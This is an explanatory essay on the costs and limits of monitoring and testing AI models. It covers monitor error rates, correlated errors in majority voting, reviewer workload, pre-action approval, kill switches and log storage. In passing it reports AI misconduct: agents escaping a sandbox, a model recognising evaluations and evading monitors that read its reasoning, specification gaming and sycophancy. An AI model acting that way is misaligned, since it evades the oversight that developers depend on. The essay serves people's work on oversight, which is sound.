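Asking for evidence made three of the four monitors flag more responses but did not clearly help them tell the two kinds of response apart. Qwen3-14B improved on both measures, though its error rates were still high. Sycophancy was often hard to spot. DeepSeek-V3 missed a third of sycophantic responses with the basic prompt and half when the prompt included worked examples.

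These rates would be far too high for a monitor that acts alone. A false alarm rate of 36% would mean 3.6 million flags a day in the chat service, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 300,000 hours. But ordinary traffic is easier to monitor than the benchmark, where many of the harmless responses answer a request that contains bait for misconduct, which can mislead a monitor. Some of the false alarms may also be correct, because one set of "harmless" responses contains the one people preferred from each pair, and the preferred response to a harmful request can still be harmful. The models are also old, and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better in the tests by Pramod and colleagues, although those covered other kinds of misconduct.

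Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. A monitor trained on all the data at once still missed 70% of a kind of specification gaming it hadn't seen in training, compared with 49% before any training. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A cheap specialized monitor can therefore replace an expensive one for a known kind of misconduct, but the operator still needs a more general monitor for other kinds.

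### When a second verdict adds something

At $300 a day, the operator of the chat service could easily pay for five flagship verdicts on every flag. The benefit depends on how often the verdicts are wrong about the same cases. If each verdict is a score, ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two scores and k is the number of scores:

variance of the average error = variance of one error × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

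Averaging five scores cuts the variance to 20% of a single score's if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of scores can bring the variance below 50%.

Suppose a monitor misses 20% of harmful cases. A majority vote of five such monitors would miss only 5.8% if their errors were independent. But suppose the operator runs one monitor five times, and it misses the same 15% of cases every time and another 5% by chance. The majority vote would still miss 15.2%, because repetition removes most of the chance errors but none of the repeated ones.

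A majority vote can't help if the individual verdicts are no better than guesses. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which would matter if developers had AI systems do that research. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. A model has to pick the better proposal in each pair.

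The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Random guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so 60% is borderline evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at general agent tasks.

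Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Substitution gains can't lower the cost of a skill that even the best model has barely shown.

If Fable 5's errors were independent, a majority of 25 verdicts per pair would be right about 85% of the time. But if the model gives the same answer to a pair every time, the majority is no more accurate than a single verdict. Majority voting leaves a model that is right 50% of the time at 50%, and it lowers accuracy for a model whose independent verdicts are right less than half the time.

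The test may understate what models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Judging research proposals is much more open-ended than spotting a stolen password, so these results don't suggest that monitors of ordinary misconduct perform at chance.

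### Tests throughout training

According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, OpenAI also tests whether monitors can still detect mistakes and unsafe behavior from what a model writes and does.

Running AISI's hacking tests 50 times would cost $177,500, adding 0.2 to 0.4% to a training bill of $50 million to $100 million. Spending $1,000 per run to get two years' warning of what attackers could afford would raise that to $17.8 million. Looking for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs per round, or $1.5 million for 50 rounds at $10 a run. Only more efficient serving, shorter tests or fewer rounds can reduce these costs. If serving costs halved every year, the cost of the $17.8 million program would fall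 to $1 million in about four years.

People's time limits testing more than computation does. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical attempt cost $168, so all 12 cost roughly $2,000. A free model would have saved AISI only that money, and AISI would still need to build a harder test. A typical attempt also took 15 hours, so a developer that waited for the result before continuing would lose most of a day each time.

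Evaluations also need secure places to run. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI left many workloads paused in August while it moved them to more secure environments, at significant cost. Evaluations need monitoring too, since the July incident began during a hacking evaluation for which OpenAI hadn't switched on its misconduct monitors. A developer that tests more often therefore has more to monitor. Running more tests also doesn't help if the model behaves differently when tested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

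### Investigators and the people behind them

If each flag takes five minutes to review, 5,000 flags a day take about 417 hours, which would require 52 people working eight-hour shifts. The $1 per alert in the earlier examples would cover five minutes of review only if reviewers cost $12 an hour. At $60 an hour, review costs $5 per flag, or $25,000 a day, nine times as much as the small model that reads all the traffic.

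If a flagship model rechecks the flags and clears 98% of the false alarms, people have 193 flags left to review, which takes 16 hours a day. If it clears only half, the review takes 212 hours a day. Cybersecurity teams already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and miss important ones. Faster review doesn't entirely solve the problem because some cases need expert knowledge, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out. When an AI agent at a bank turns down a new client, for example, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory.

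OpenAI uses agents to prepare such cases. When its reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent reads the whole history, checks the evaluation's purpose, and reconstructs what happened. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment. A security investigator looks for cases that need immediate action, and an alignment investigator looks for behavior worth studying. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the trace with network records before anyone gets an alert.

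A flagship investigation costs about $8, which is more than five minutes of a reviewer's time. Investigating all 5,000 flags would cost $40,000 a day, so the operator should save these investigations for cases that would take a person more than about eight minutes. Reconstructing a 300-message trace would probably take that long. If the cost per investigation fell below $5, investigating every flag would be cheaper than having people review them all. That may happen soon, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. These comparisons hold only if the agent's conclusions are reliable enough for people to skip the cases it clears.

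The assumption that more reviews of the same trace will correct a mistake needs testing. After the September incident, OpenAI found that its system had sometimes treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as evidence that the agent hadn't reached an outside service, although the requests had gone out. Network records could correct that mistake, but five more reviews of the same trace might repeat it.

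### When the verdict has to come first

Cheap monitoring is often slow, because large batches and overnight jobs cost the least. This delay is acceptable for attacks that take hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in at Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an alert after 30 minutes would have left time to stop it. The same alert would come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database in one second.

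The monitor has to approve actions like that before the agent takes them. The reasoning monitor that Fayyazi and colleagues tested took 33 seconds per action, which would add 110 minutes to a task with 200 actions. If the agent needed approval for only 7.2% of its actions, the share in OpenAI's Codex snapshot, the delay would fall to about 8 minutes. A faster monitor would help more than a cheaper one, and a probe would add almost no delay. AI News reports that OpenAI plans to block high-risk actions by its internal agents before they happen.

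People can be much slower than the monitor. In the September incident, the alert came after 15 minutes and a reviewer began work three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central switch that OpenAI has since built. A model's serving software must request permission before producing output, and the model stops within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job. The model that monitors each frontier training run can trigger the switch without waiting for a person. If the switch fails, it blocks all the models it controls until it is working again.

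OpenAI also expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This limits the damage from a slow review but makes false alarms expensive. If a training run uses 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, each hour it is paused costs $20,000, as much as a week of monitoring in the chat example.

### Keeping logs without exposing users

Storing plain-text logs is cheap. At about four bytes per token, a year of the chat service's traffic takes up 29 terabytes, which would cost about $600 a month to keep at $20 per terabyte a month. Srikumar and Nguyen, however, say that the cost of retaining and processing complete logs becomes impractical.

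If the operator logs the full input of every model call, each entry repeats the earlier messages. For the 300-message trace, the log then contains 11.25 million input tokens, 75 times the trace's 150,000. Saving each message only once avoids this. Files, screenshots and network records can still take up far more space than the text, and a search system for the logs costs extra.

To save money, Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more monitoring for high-stakes agents and logs that omit some reasoning steps and tool calls. Reviewers' time is scarce, so it makes sense to concentrate on risky agents. Omitting steps is harder to justify at these storage prices, because the operator can't later search for something it didn't record. Srikumar and Nguyen compare partial logging to network security, where operators may log one data packet in 1,000. That rate works for spotting unusual volumes of traffic,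 but it would nearly always miss a single harmful command in a 300-message trace.

Their objection about scattered records holds however far prices fall. A bank's agent may run on one company's model, use another company's software and consult a third company's credit files. The bank can't check steps it has no record of. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for traces, but it would help only if the companies also agreed to exchange the records.

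Privacy remains a problem too, though cheaper models can reduce how much people have to read. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reads whole sessions, but people see only the ones that look problematic. In the chat service, reviewing all 5,000 daily flags would mean reading 4,900 conversations from innocent users. If a second check cleared 98% of those false alarms, reviewers would read only 98 of them. The stored archive is a harder problem, because keeping it for years lets the operator search for newly discovered failures but also leaves more private data to steal or misuse.

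Srikumar and Nguyen also answer critics who would restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They argue that restrictions matter but work only against failures that someone has predicted. The July incident supports this argument, since the agents escaped a sandbox meant to contain them. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and now monitors most uses of its best models, inside and outside the company.

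### Human participants and access to models

Some evaluations measure how much a model helps people, so they need human participants. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's results from two exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. In each, 16 participants had to complete a task within 16 hours. Thirteen in the virus exercise and 14 in the rare earths exercise said they couldn't have done so without the model.

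If everyone used the full time, participants spent 512 hours on the two exercises. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, their time would cost $51,200. If each participant used as many tokens as a typical attempt on Zero Energy, the model would cost about $5,400. Free tokens would save less than a tenth of the combined cost, and a smaller share once the experts who graded the results are included. The samples are also small. A result of 13 out of 16 has a 95% interval of about 54 to 96%, and halving its width would take roughly 64 participants.

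Outside testers also depend on developers for access to models. METR, for example, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. AISI tested versions of OpenAI's models without the public safeguards against hacking, so it could measure what the models can do but not how well those safeguards work. A larger computing budget wouldn't have given either group a different version to test.
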